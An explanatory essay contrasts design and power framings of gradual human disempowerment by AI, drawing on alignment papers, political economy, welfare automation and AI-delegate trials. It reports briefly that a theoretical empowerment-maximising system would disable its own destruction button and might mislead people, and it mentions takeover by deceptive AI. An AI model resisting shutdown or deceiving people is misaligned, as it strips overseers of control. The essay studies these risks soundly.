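# Why engineers and social scientists frame human disempowerment by AI differently

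## What do the two sides disagree about?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgment, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Many earlier warnings about AI concerned a machine that deceives its makers and then seizes control. In gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries and households instead hand over one task after another, usually for a sensible reason, until people have little say in how their societies run.

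People who take human disempowerment by AI seriously disagree about what kind of problem it is. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what people want, tend to see it as a fault in design. Political economists, who study how power and economic life shape each other, and legal scholars tend to see it as a question of who owns and controls AI. A legislature that accepts the design account will pay for testing and safety research, while one that accepts the ownership account is more likely to rewrite labour law or tax AI companies.

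### The argument for gradual disempowerment

80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, splits the paper's argument into six claims. In slightly different words they are these:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human interests, at least roughly.
2. Several things keep them doing so: votes, consumer spending, and the plain fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
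3. A system that runs on AI instead of people will serve people less well.
4. AI will win many of the key roles anyway, partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly than people do.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to go the same way.
6. Human influence could therefore shrink across all of them, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

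The argument depends mostly on claim 2. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit alignment, which exists because institutions depend on people. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and their wages give them a say, as customers, in what firms produce. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them at least minimally content. Officials also have discretion, so when an order is cruel or stupid, some of the many people needed to carry it out will soften it, delay it or refuse. Culture depends on people because they make the songs, news and arguments and choose which ones to pass on. Much of this protection is a by-product of institutions needing people, so it could disappear without anyone voting to remove it.

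Claim 4 explains why people would go along. In 80,000 Hours' story, a financial firm installs AI traders and beats its rivals, so the rivals install them too. The early adopters do well. Later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI, the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

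Claim 5 matters because it rules out the usual remedy, which is for voters who dislike how the economy affects them to turn to the state. *Position*, the version that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented at a machine learning conference that July, argues that economic power shapes politics and culture, and that cultural shifts alter how people vote and spend. By the time citizens turn to the state, it may depend on AI companies for revenue and on AI systems for staff.

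Each step has its doubters. Claim 1 looks too generous in light of wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours concedes this but replies that, on balance, populations have grown, become richer and lived longer. Advanced AI might also help people notice and fix the problem, which would stop the process well before claim 6. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a premise behind the whole list, that AI progress will continue without interruption. This objection concerns how far the process would go, and it is much weaker against the early stages, because public agencies are already using today's AI systems for work that clerks used to do.

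### Setting a problem and solving it

Two people could accept all six claims and still disagree about what the problem is. Donald Schön's distinction between problem solving and problem setting helps explain how. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), Schön, who studied how professionals think, criticised the idea that their work consists of picking the best means to an agreed end. That idea leaves out problem setting, in which people decide what choice they face, what they want from it and what means they may use.

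His example is a road. Planners start with a muddle of geography, money and politics. Once they have somehow decided which road to build, they can work out how to build it using existing techniques. Then the road destroys a neighbourhood, and they face a muddle again. They could not have used road-building techniques to decide whether the neighbourhood was part of the problem.

Schön also noticed that some professionals stop seeing facts that do not fit the problem as they have set it. Others put such facts into what he called "junk categories". For example, technical analysts sometimes blame "politics" when their recommendations fail. A political economist would regard politics as the part most in need of analysis.

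Problem framing means deciding what counts as the problem, its cause and an acceptable remedy. For some problems, this decision nearly settles the answer. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell whether a solution works. Poverty is a wicked problem. Someone who attributes it to a weak regional economy will tend to recommend an economic policy, while someone who attributes it to a lack of skills will tend to recommend a training programme. Rittel and Webber thought that analysts choose between such explanations mostly according to their world view. If they were right, experts on AI could agree on every fact about disempowerment and still recommend different things.

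The way a choice is framed can change what people choose. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 deaths, 22 percent did. The experiment is only a partial guide to the dispute over AI because its two descriptions were logically equivalent, whereas engineers and social scientists attribute disempowerment to different causes, and one of their accounts could be wrong.

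### The design framing and the power framing

In Entman's definition, a frame consists of a problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a suggested remedy. We can compare the two sides by asking four questions: what is the problem, what causes it, who could apply a remedy, and how would anyone know that the remedy had worked? The moral judgments need no separate question because they show in the answers to these four.

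| | Design framing | Power framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | Systems pursue something other than what people want. | Some people run AI for their own ends, and the people it affects cannot stop them. |
| What caused it? | Someone specified or built the system badly, or did not understand it. | A few hold the AI and what goes into it; everyone else bargains from weakness. |
| Who can act? | Researchers, developers and the bodies that set technical standards | Legislatures, courts, unions and organised groups of affected people |
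| What counts as success? | The system reliably does what people want, and goes on doing so. | The people affected can change the system's goals or refuse it. |

The "system" in the design column can also be an economy or a state. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for these too, and their remedies include taxes and stronger democratic procedures as well as technical research.

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy is an unusually blunt advocate of the power framing. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that the important conflicts over AI are between people, and that talk of humans against machines hides this. He defines an AI system as one that maximises some measurable objective. Because automated decisions create winners and losers, he thinks the real conflict is over which objective the system should have. In his view, critics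 usually miss this when they complain that a system maximises badly, for example that a court's risk scores fail to identify the defendants who will reoffend. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective. Kasy wants the people affected to share in that choice, perhaps through panels of citizens drawn by lot, like juries.

### One welfare agency, two lists of remedies

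An imaginary welfare agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI can illustrate the disagreement, and most of its features exist in real agencies. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes American unemployment offices that received up to 33 times their normal volume of claims during the pandemic. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money. An agency in that position has good reasons to automate, and the human service it would replace was also flawed. In 2023, officials handled nearly half of all denials of food aid improperly or without adequate notice.

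Outright replacement is further than many agencies say they will go. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process claims, though Democrats in Congress worry about staffing there (Robles 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). But suppose the imaginary agency does dismiss its caseworkers and has an AI system read the applications, decide them and write the letters. Some months later, families who qualify for help are losing it.

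Someone with the design framing will look for the defect. Perhaps a contractor encoded a rule wrongly, or the agency skipped the testing. There are plenty of precedents. Michigan's automated fraud detector accused nearly 40,000 applicants and was wrong 93 percent of the time, as Ho and colleagues recount. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, and thousands of residents lost hours. The lawyer who successfully sued over it says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. The remedies follow from the diagnosis:

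- try the system in a few small counties before using it statewide;
- compare its errors with those of caseworkers on the same files;
- watch for sudden drops in the number of eligible people;
- build it so that an official can trace the reason for each decision, and send doubtful cases to a person.

If the repaired system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, the problem is solved. Michigan also fits Kasy's argument poorly. People may well have disagreed about how aggressively the state should look for fraud, but a detector that is wrong 93 percent of the time fails at its own objective.

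The power framing starts earlier, with the agency's reasons for buying the system. Under a recent federal law, most American states whose payment error rate in SNAP, the main food-aid programme, is 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay up to 15 percent of the benefits themselves. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, and Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags problem cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, which go into a separate measure. A state could therefore lower the error rate that determines what it pays while turning away more families who qualify, even with the software working as intended.

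In New Zealand, the fight is openly about who decides. In June 2026 the Public Service Association, the country's main public-sector union, objected in *Government Cuts* (2026) that the government had rushed through a law allowing automated welfare decisions while planning to cut 8,700 public jobs. Two months later the union warned in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that the welfare ministry no longer had the staff to monitor its automated decisions. A union has jobs to defend, so its forecast of more mistakes needs independent support. Its complaint about how the government made the decision would still hold even if the forecast turned out wrong.

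For the imaginary agency, this way of seeing things produces another list:

- give claimants a right to a human decision, and keep paying them while they appeal;
- put claimants and staff on the body that sets the system's objective;
- make the agency bargain with its workers before it dismisses them;
- stop vendors from withholding the system's workings as trade secrets;
- change the federal penalty, so that a wrongful denial costs a state as much as an overpayment.

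Some measures could go on either list. FNS, the food-aid office of the US Department of Agriculture, requires states to notify it when they substantially increase their reliance on automation for work that civil servants used to do. Technical staff can then check the system, and opponents can organise if the notice becomes public. Human review is harder to place. In the design framing, a reviewer is there to catch errors, so the agency can reasonably let the reviewer go once the AI makes fewer errors than the reviewer does. In the power framing, the reviewer is someone who can refuse an order, and whom a claimant can argue with and a court can question. Better software does not replace any of that. Human review also connects a single office to the larger argument, because caseworkers with discretion are among the people Kulveit and colleagues expect states to stop needing. But the power framing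 has an awkward result too, since an agency could rehire every caseworker and satisfy the union, yet return to mishandling half its denials.

"Engineer" and "social scientist" are rough labels for the people on either side. Kasy is an economist, but the Stone Center (2025), which interviewed him about his book, also describes him as an expert on machine learning. Daniel Ho is a law professor at Stanford with a courtesy post in computer science. Ho and colleagues propose testing, which is one of the engineers' remedies, but they defend it on legal grounds. They argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, obliges an agency to measure how often its AI gets cases wrong. Kulveit and colleagues come mostly from AI research, but they rest much of their case on wages, taxes and the discretion of officials.

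A few people who adopt the other field's framing do not disprove the tendency, but they do show that a degree alone cannot determine a person's framing. Even a strong correlation between field and framing would leave the cause open. A student who already distrusts concentrated power may choose law or political economy for that reason, and one who likes building things may choose computer science. Researchers would have to test whether training produces the two framings or whether people who already hold them choose different fields.

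## How do alignment researchers make disempowerment a design problem?

Alignment research began with single systems. A developer trains a system to pursue a goal, but the system learns a slightly different one, and researchers try to find out why and correct it. To treat the loss of human influence the same way, researchers have to describe a whole society as if it were one of these systems. Kulveit and colleagues do this explicitly enough that a reader can follow each step.

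### From a society to a system

These researchers begin with the inputs and outputs of an economy, a state or a culture. In their economic example, a cup of coffee reaches the customer because farmers, hauliers and baristas all want an income. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so people drive most of the demand and most of the supply. States take in taxes, soldiers and obedience, and provide schools and courts. The researchers borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture, in which recipes, songs and ideologies compete for human hosts, and an ideology that ruins its hosts tends to die out with them.

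No one can call a system of this kind faulty until it has a target. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define that target as what humans want, "individually or collectively", and their chapter headings accordingly refer to a "Misaligned Economy", "Misaligned Culture" and "Misaligned States". They add that they do not intend to argue about whether existing systems are ethical or just. This restriction is sensible because their argument needs only the premise that something now keeps institutions roughly responsive to people, which a libertarian and a socialist could both accept. But it also leaves out the question on which those two disagree, and the question of whose wants count when people want different things.

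Culture fits this scheme badly because it shapes what people want, which makes those wants of little use as a standard for regulating it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That may be true, but it changes the target from what people want to what is good for them.

Once there is a target, researchers can describe disempowerment as drift away from it. They treat wages, taxes and the discretion of officials as feedback, which weakens as AI takes over the work. Something similar happens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often answer to them less. The authors stress that the drift can occur even while each AI system does what its operator specified. They note that much of the existing debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they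 ask readers to also consider that power might pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. This framing is problem setting in Schön's sense, and most of their recommendations follow from it.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring the drift. They would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular culture still comes from people. The complexity of new laws could serve as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. They admit that for many of these systems we have no outside reference point. A falling human share would show that people contribute less, but showing that the system serves them worse would take further evidence.

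Their second category, limits on AI influence, contains much that a trade unionist would sign:

- compulsory human oversight of critical decisions;
- restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets;
- progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to redistribute money and partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors;
- cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or that answers to nobody.

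"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. It says the work will need economists, political scientists and sociologists as well as technical fixes.

Still, they expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind others. Redistribution can also weaken citizens' hold on the government, because if they come to live on payments from a state that taxes AI profits, the state no longer needs their taxes. A political economist considering the same tax would probably begin with who will fight for it and who will oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss lobbying, with the tobacco industry as an example, but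 mainly as a way for trouble in one system to spread to another.

To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that represent individuals. They doubt that more democracy would be enough. They think direct democracy might satisfy citizens' preferences less well in the long run, because it would expose the state to a culture that had itself stopped serving human interests. They treat the vote as a control mechanism and judge it by how well the results match what citizens want, whereas many supporters of democracy value a vote because it belongs to the voter, whatever it produces.

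The last category, system-wide alignment, is the most ambitious and the least developed. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of interacting people and machines, but it mostly names the field and leaves the research to others. Raymond Douglas, a co-author, later acknowledged in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* that the paper was mostly about how things might go wrong, while many readers wanted solutions. He responded with a list of projects, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

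### AI delegates that bargain for people

Others have worked out specific remedies in much more detail. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ on what to optimise and how to judge success.

| Proposal | What to optimise | Who does the optimising | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegates | Each person's own preferences | An AI agent that bargains for that person | Good deals in trials; users who stay |
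| Full-stack alignment | What people value on reflection | Designers of AI systems, markets and public bodies | People judge the process and its results fair |
| Empowerment measures | How many goals people could attain, with most weight on the weakest | The AI system itself | Proofs about small model worlds, with trials to follow |

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for delegates in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult, which is one reason governments regulate. Krier thinks AI agents could bring its cost close to zero. Suppose you have a child with asthma. Your agent could charge delivery trucks a fee to enter your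 street, and each truck's agent would either pay or take another route. If a factory's owners want to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a collective price. Krier writes that governance "shifts from statute to thermostat", with prices adjusting as preferences change.

This proposal partly answers the power framing, because it would give scattered people more bargaining strength, but it does not settle which rights they start with. Krier concedes that somebody must first decide whether residents have a right to clean air or truckers have a right to pollute. He accepts that this is a constitutional choice and that the state must enforce the resulting contracts. He would also subsidise agents for people who cannot afford them.

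The idea has state backing in Britain, where Obadia (2026) wrote the thesis for a programme at ARIA, a government research funder. The thesis describes a future in which AI agents are "our faithful representatives". Researchers can already test how faithfully agents represent people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company each offered a book and let an agent trade it for another. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

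An earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), raises a harder problem. The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its Claude models interviewed them and then haggled over their real belongings without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran parallel markets, whose deals nobody carried out, in which Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented some people and the weaker Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. A broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

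The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters for Krier's proposal because he relies on competition to keep agents loyal and expects users to spot a bad agent quickly and leave it. The experiment is weak evidence about labour contracts, since the participants were volunteers from one company trading ping-pong balls. But raising the stakes would not by itself let customers see what a better agent could have got them.

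Another question is who supplies the delegate and writes its rules. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, an analysis by economists, results will depend on whether agents work inside one platform or across several. Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent can serve its client and still reach fair outcomes, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. The company is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

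Even a loyal AI delegate cannot prevent some harms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines the idea of giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer. In its economic model, a firm that automates too much harms other firms, because people who lose their wages buy less from everyone. A deal between one firm and its own workers cannot fix that. The firms could in theory make a deal with one another, but there are too many of them to sustain it.

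### Full-stack alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose changing institutions along with AI. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's many co-authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even an AI system perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with everyone else's. Their main example is social media, where part of what the user wants is lost at each level. The user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation system records as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue.

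These researchers trace much of the problem to how institutions represent values. A list of preferences doesn't show whether someone cherishes a thing or is addicted to it, and a written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what helping means, so a system has to infer it. They want "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what a person cares about and why, which an assistant, a market and a regulator could all use.

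In one existing method, for example, researchers asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". An AI interviewer then asked what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, and some of them came to name things like the chance to consult a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether a person grows wiser by moving from one such value to another, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

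That figure is impressive for a subject like abortion, but it concerns a procedure for collecting values, and a company or ministry would still need a reason to obey the result. For markets, Edelman and colleagues suggest payment as the reason. An AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users at once and pay an AI company according to how much the users' lives had improved, by the users' own standards. They list how to measure that improvement without inviting manipulation as an open question, and they describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical".

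Edelman and colleagues' summary of possible failures clearly shows how they translate social problems into problems of system design. One entry is the loss of human agency as human labour becomes less valuable. The causes they list include economic measures that ignore flourishing, and the remedies include robust metrics that account for it. In another entry, a powerful private actor uses AI to win permits for a project that displaces a large number of people before they can respond. They attribute this partly to slow polling and propose AI-powered deliberation to help the public respond faster. They mention the private actor's power when describing the failure but do not list it as a cause.

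### Putting a number on power

The most literal version of the design framing defines human power mathematically and tells an AI system to increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with the idea that a person has power if she could attain many different goals, whatever she happens to want. The AI never has to learn her actual goals. For each possible goal it estimates *C*, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. It then squares these numbers and adds them up:

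*N* = *C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …

*N* is roughly the number of goals she can reach, and her power in bits is log₂ *N*. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, *N* = 2 and she has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, there are four possible outcomes and she can reach each with a probability of one half, so *N* = 4 × (½)² = 1 and her power is zero.

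To add up the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that favours the weakest. At its simplest setting it is:

total = −log₂(1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂ + …)

If two people have two options each, the bracket contains ½ + ½ = 1, and the total is zero. If the first person then loses one option and the second person's options increase to a million, the bracket contains 1 + 0.000001, and the total falls slightly. Under this setting, no gain to the second person can make up for leaving the first person with only one option.

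An earlier version of the work turns values into engineering even more explicitly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) list the properties they want beside the design choices that should produce them. To protect a human's last bit of power, for example, they specify setting the parameter ξ (xi) to at least 1.

The AI favours actions that raise the total over time, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because the authors expect the measure to miss something important about power. So far they have tested the idea by proving theorems about very small imaginary worlds. Some results are reassuring. In one set-up, a system that knows its user gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time would ask for a single confirmation before acting. The system would also avoid offering so many options that people choose badly.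 A less reassuring result is that, for most settings, it would usually let people pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good if they pressed it. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them to coordinate.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these last effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power as measured. But this defence relies on the measure, which they say is almost certainly incomplete. They also leave for later work the influence one person has over what another can do, which is what many social scientists mean by power.

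### What the design framing gains

Despite these gaps, each proposal is specific enough for someone to show where it fails. *The AI Layoff Trap* could identify the harm that delegates cannot address because the case for delegates specifies who bargains with whom. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues base their warning about redistribution on a specific mechanism, the loss of the state's need for taxpayers, so anyone who favours redistribution can look for ways to replace that need.

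Measurement can also reveal a disadvantage that the people affected cannot see. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents thought their deals were fair, so they had no complaint to take to a union or a court. Their losses became visible only when different models were compared on the same items. This is an advantage over approaches that wait for the affected people to object. However, the best measurements so far cover sales of items such as books and second-hand bicycles. For whole economies and states, researchers have little more than a list of things to measure.

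Researchers can also run trials, where early mistakes may do little harm. One participant in Project Deal discovered that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Heitzig and Potham found the disabled button on paper, before anyone had built the machine. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) provides a test that falls between paper analysis and real-world trials, a benchmark that checks whether self-interested AI agents can write and keep agreements that benefit both sides.

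Formal work also forces people to state their values precisely, a merit that critics of the design framing tend to overlook. A minister can praise fairness without saying how large a gain for one citizen would justify the loss of another's last real choice, but Heitzig and Potham have to pick a value for ξ, which sets their aversion to inequality. They accept that this aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

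## How do legal scholars and political economists make it a problem of power?

If a company built Heitzig and Potham's system, someone there would choose the value of ξ. An alignment researcher would want to know whether that person had chosen well. Political economists and legal scholars would be more interested in why that person got to choose and what everyone else could do about it.

Many political economists trace the problem to who controls the data, computers and other things that AI needs. Legal scholars trace it further back, to the rules of property, contract and liability without which nobody could own these things or profit from them. Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, blame the pursuit of economic growth, which they think would push even well-meaning owners in a bad direction.

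| | Where the trouble starts | Main remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political economists | A few companies control what AI needs, and so choose its goals. | Give the people affected a say in those goals. | Legislatures, under pressure from workers, consumers and voters |
| Legal scholars | Legal rules give some people power over others, and make AI agents hard to hold to account. | Rewrite the rules on ownership, duties and liability. | Legislatures, courts and regulators |
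| Ecological economists | The economy rewards growth, whatever that does to people or nature. | Cap the use of resources and take the profit motive out of AI. | Governments acting together, with citizens' assemblies |

### Control of data and computing power

Kasy makes the economic argument at length in his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025). The title plays on Marx's "means of production" and refers to data, computing power, expertise and energy. He uses the statistics of machine learning to explain why so few companies control these resources.

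A model that makes predictions can go wrong in two ways. With too little data, it mistakes accidents in its training examples for general patterns. If it is too simple, it misses patterns that are really there. More data helps with the first problem and a larger model with the second, but larger models need more computing power. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind estimated how the error of a language model falls as it grows:

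error = *E* + *A*/*P*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*T*⁰·²⁸

Here *P* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *T* is the amount of training text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. Because the exponents are small, halving the middle term takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. Doing both takes roughly 90 times as much computation.

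Kasy concludes that nobody could win this race with clever algorithms alone. By February 2026 OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion, much of which it spent on computing, and non-commercial developers could no longer keep up. A few companies also dominate the supply of hardware. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

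Companies that control these inputs use them to control a chatbot's goals mostly in the later stages of training. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to give answers that human raters prefer, using criteria the developer sets. Kasy thinks the owner's values enter most openly at this stage. His example is Grok, a chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which he says became a regular source of far-right and antisemitic posts. But an engineer could also attribute those posts to a faulty adjustment that nobody intended.

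He is more persuasive on why people cannot protect themselves individually. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets individuals withhold, delete or share data about themselves. Suppose a health insurer asks patients for their medical records and promises "differential privacy", a technique that adds random noise so that nobody who sees the results can tell whether a particular person's record was included. Each patient can safely agree. But the insurer still learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease. Without breaching anyone's privacy, it can then refuse cover to everyone who has those traits, including people who never shared any data.

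This is also a problem for Krier's AI delegates, since an agent that guards one person's records cannot stop an insurer from learning the same pattern from other people's. A law against refusing cover on such grounds would work, but that is a collective decision, which is what Kasy wants. Leaving a company that behaves badly is also hard. People stay on a social network because their friends are there. Phone companies connect calls to their rivals' customers, and social networks could do something similar, but their owners prefer to keep users from leaving.

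Besides citizens' panels drawn by lot, Kasy suggests "liquid democracy", in which people either vote on a question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on in turn. He does not expect AI companies to adopt these methods voluntarily, since they have to make a profit, so he looks to workers, consumers, the media and the state. A panel without legal powers could only give advice, so his remedy depends on legislatures more than its emphasis on deliberation suggests.

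### The direction of technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about technology in general. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new machines do not by themselves make ordinary people better off. According to MIT's summary of the book, working people's incomes in England stagnated during the first hundred years of industrialisation. In the Mindscape podcast interview *Daron Acemoglu on Technology, Inequality, and Power*, Acemoglu discusses how the benefits of a new technology often spread only after better institutions develop.

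A firm can use a new technology to replace its workers or to make them more productive. Replacing workers sometimes hardly raises output. With a self-service checkout, for example, the shop saves a wage and the customer does the scanning. Acemoglu and Johnson call such inventions "so-so technologies", which eliminate jobs without creating enough new wealth to compensate anyone.

To explain why a society would put up with this, Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise persuasion. People who stood to gain from a technology have often presented it as good for everyone. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal and then used his reputation to lead investors into a disastrous attempt at Panama. They think business leaders today benefit from a widespread belief that higher productivity automatically brings more and better jobs. They look to democratic institutions and organised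 labour to push investment towards "worker-friendly" technologies, which raise what each worker can produce.

*Economists Being Economists*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Acemoglu and Johnson for repeatedly writing that "we" have fallen for techno-optimism, while presumably not meaning themselves. The criticism matters because a theory of power should specify who has it. Noah Smith's *Book review* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. If no one can tell in advance which inventions will replace workers and which will help them, steering would be guesswork, even if it were done democratically.

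Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, apply this thinking to current AI. They describe its adoption at work as a series of deliberate economic decisions, and want research on workers' experience that will support organising, bargaining and new policy. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise competitive pressure. Both descriptions could be right, because a single firm may have little choice about automating even if legislators can still choose the rules under which all firms compete.

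### How law distributes power

A company controls its data centre only because the police and the courts will keep other people out. Trade secrecy law similarly protects its code, and contract law binds its users to the terms of service they click through. The corporate form lets thousands of investors pool their money while risking no more than they put in. Liability law determines whether the developer, the customer or the victim bears the cost when AI makes a mistake. Legislators and judges made these rules and could change them.

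Scholars in the law and political economy movement study such rules as sources of power. In the movement's founding statement, *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), Britton-Purdy and colleagues criticised lawyers for treating the market as a neutral zone that politics should leave alone. They argued that legal thinking built around efficiency had hidden important kinds of power, and asked lawyers to pay more attention to power, equality and democracy.

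The Australian university UTS (2026) describes law as "in the thick" of how people produce technology, which casts doubt on the familiar complaint that law always arrives too early or too late for AI. *Law and the political economy of AI production* is much more pessimistic about new regulation, arguing that none of the current statutes, treaties, export controls or technical standards will align AI with people's rights and freedoms. It adds that law has helped a few multinationals impose their own vision on the supply chains behind AI, and that regulators who ignore those supply chains will leave this power in place.

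*Law and Political Economy*, a critique from the rival school of law and economics, argues that the movement has no coherent theory and neglects empirical evidence. The criticism has some force, because showing that law helped build a monopoly does not show which change in the law would undo it. Two papers from 2026 propose more specific changes.

#### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers keep misclassifying AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, each of which brings in a different body of law. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and firms. A system is an actor in this sense if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud detector that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account would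 qualify. Calling a system an actor does not imply that it is a person or has a mind.

Next they ask who is gaining which kind of power. They distinguish economic power, control of information, control of public narratives, accepted authority and physical force. For example, a platform that sets gig workers' pay by algorithm can change the terms for each worker separately, faster than the workers can organise, so economic power moves from people to firms. To restore the balance, the workers could gain access to their own performance data and a right to bargain collectively over the algorithms that manage them.

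Their model for the whole system is the American constitution, in which James Madison and others divided power so that its holders would check one another. Some of the checks on AI would be local or temporary:

- communities could veto an AI system in their own area;
- a system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it.

Others would need a central government:

- an independent oversight body could demand evidence by subpoena;
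- organisations that use AI would have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the interests of the people affected;
- the law would keep AI out of some decisions entirely, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims;
- public bodies would have AI of their own, so that they did not have to depend on companies.

These checks would make sense even to someone who doesn't see AI as an actor, and there are reasons not to. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and ministers abandoned it after a public outcry. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take this as evidence that AI has an unusually fragile kind of legitimacy, because an algorithm cannot explain itself, apologise or promise to reform. But the ministers who had decided to use it could do all three. The episode fits at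 least as well with Kasy's view that people use AI on other people.

#### Companies run by AI

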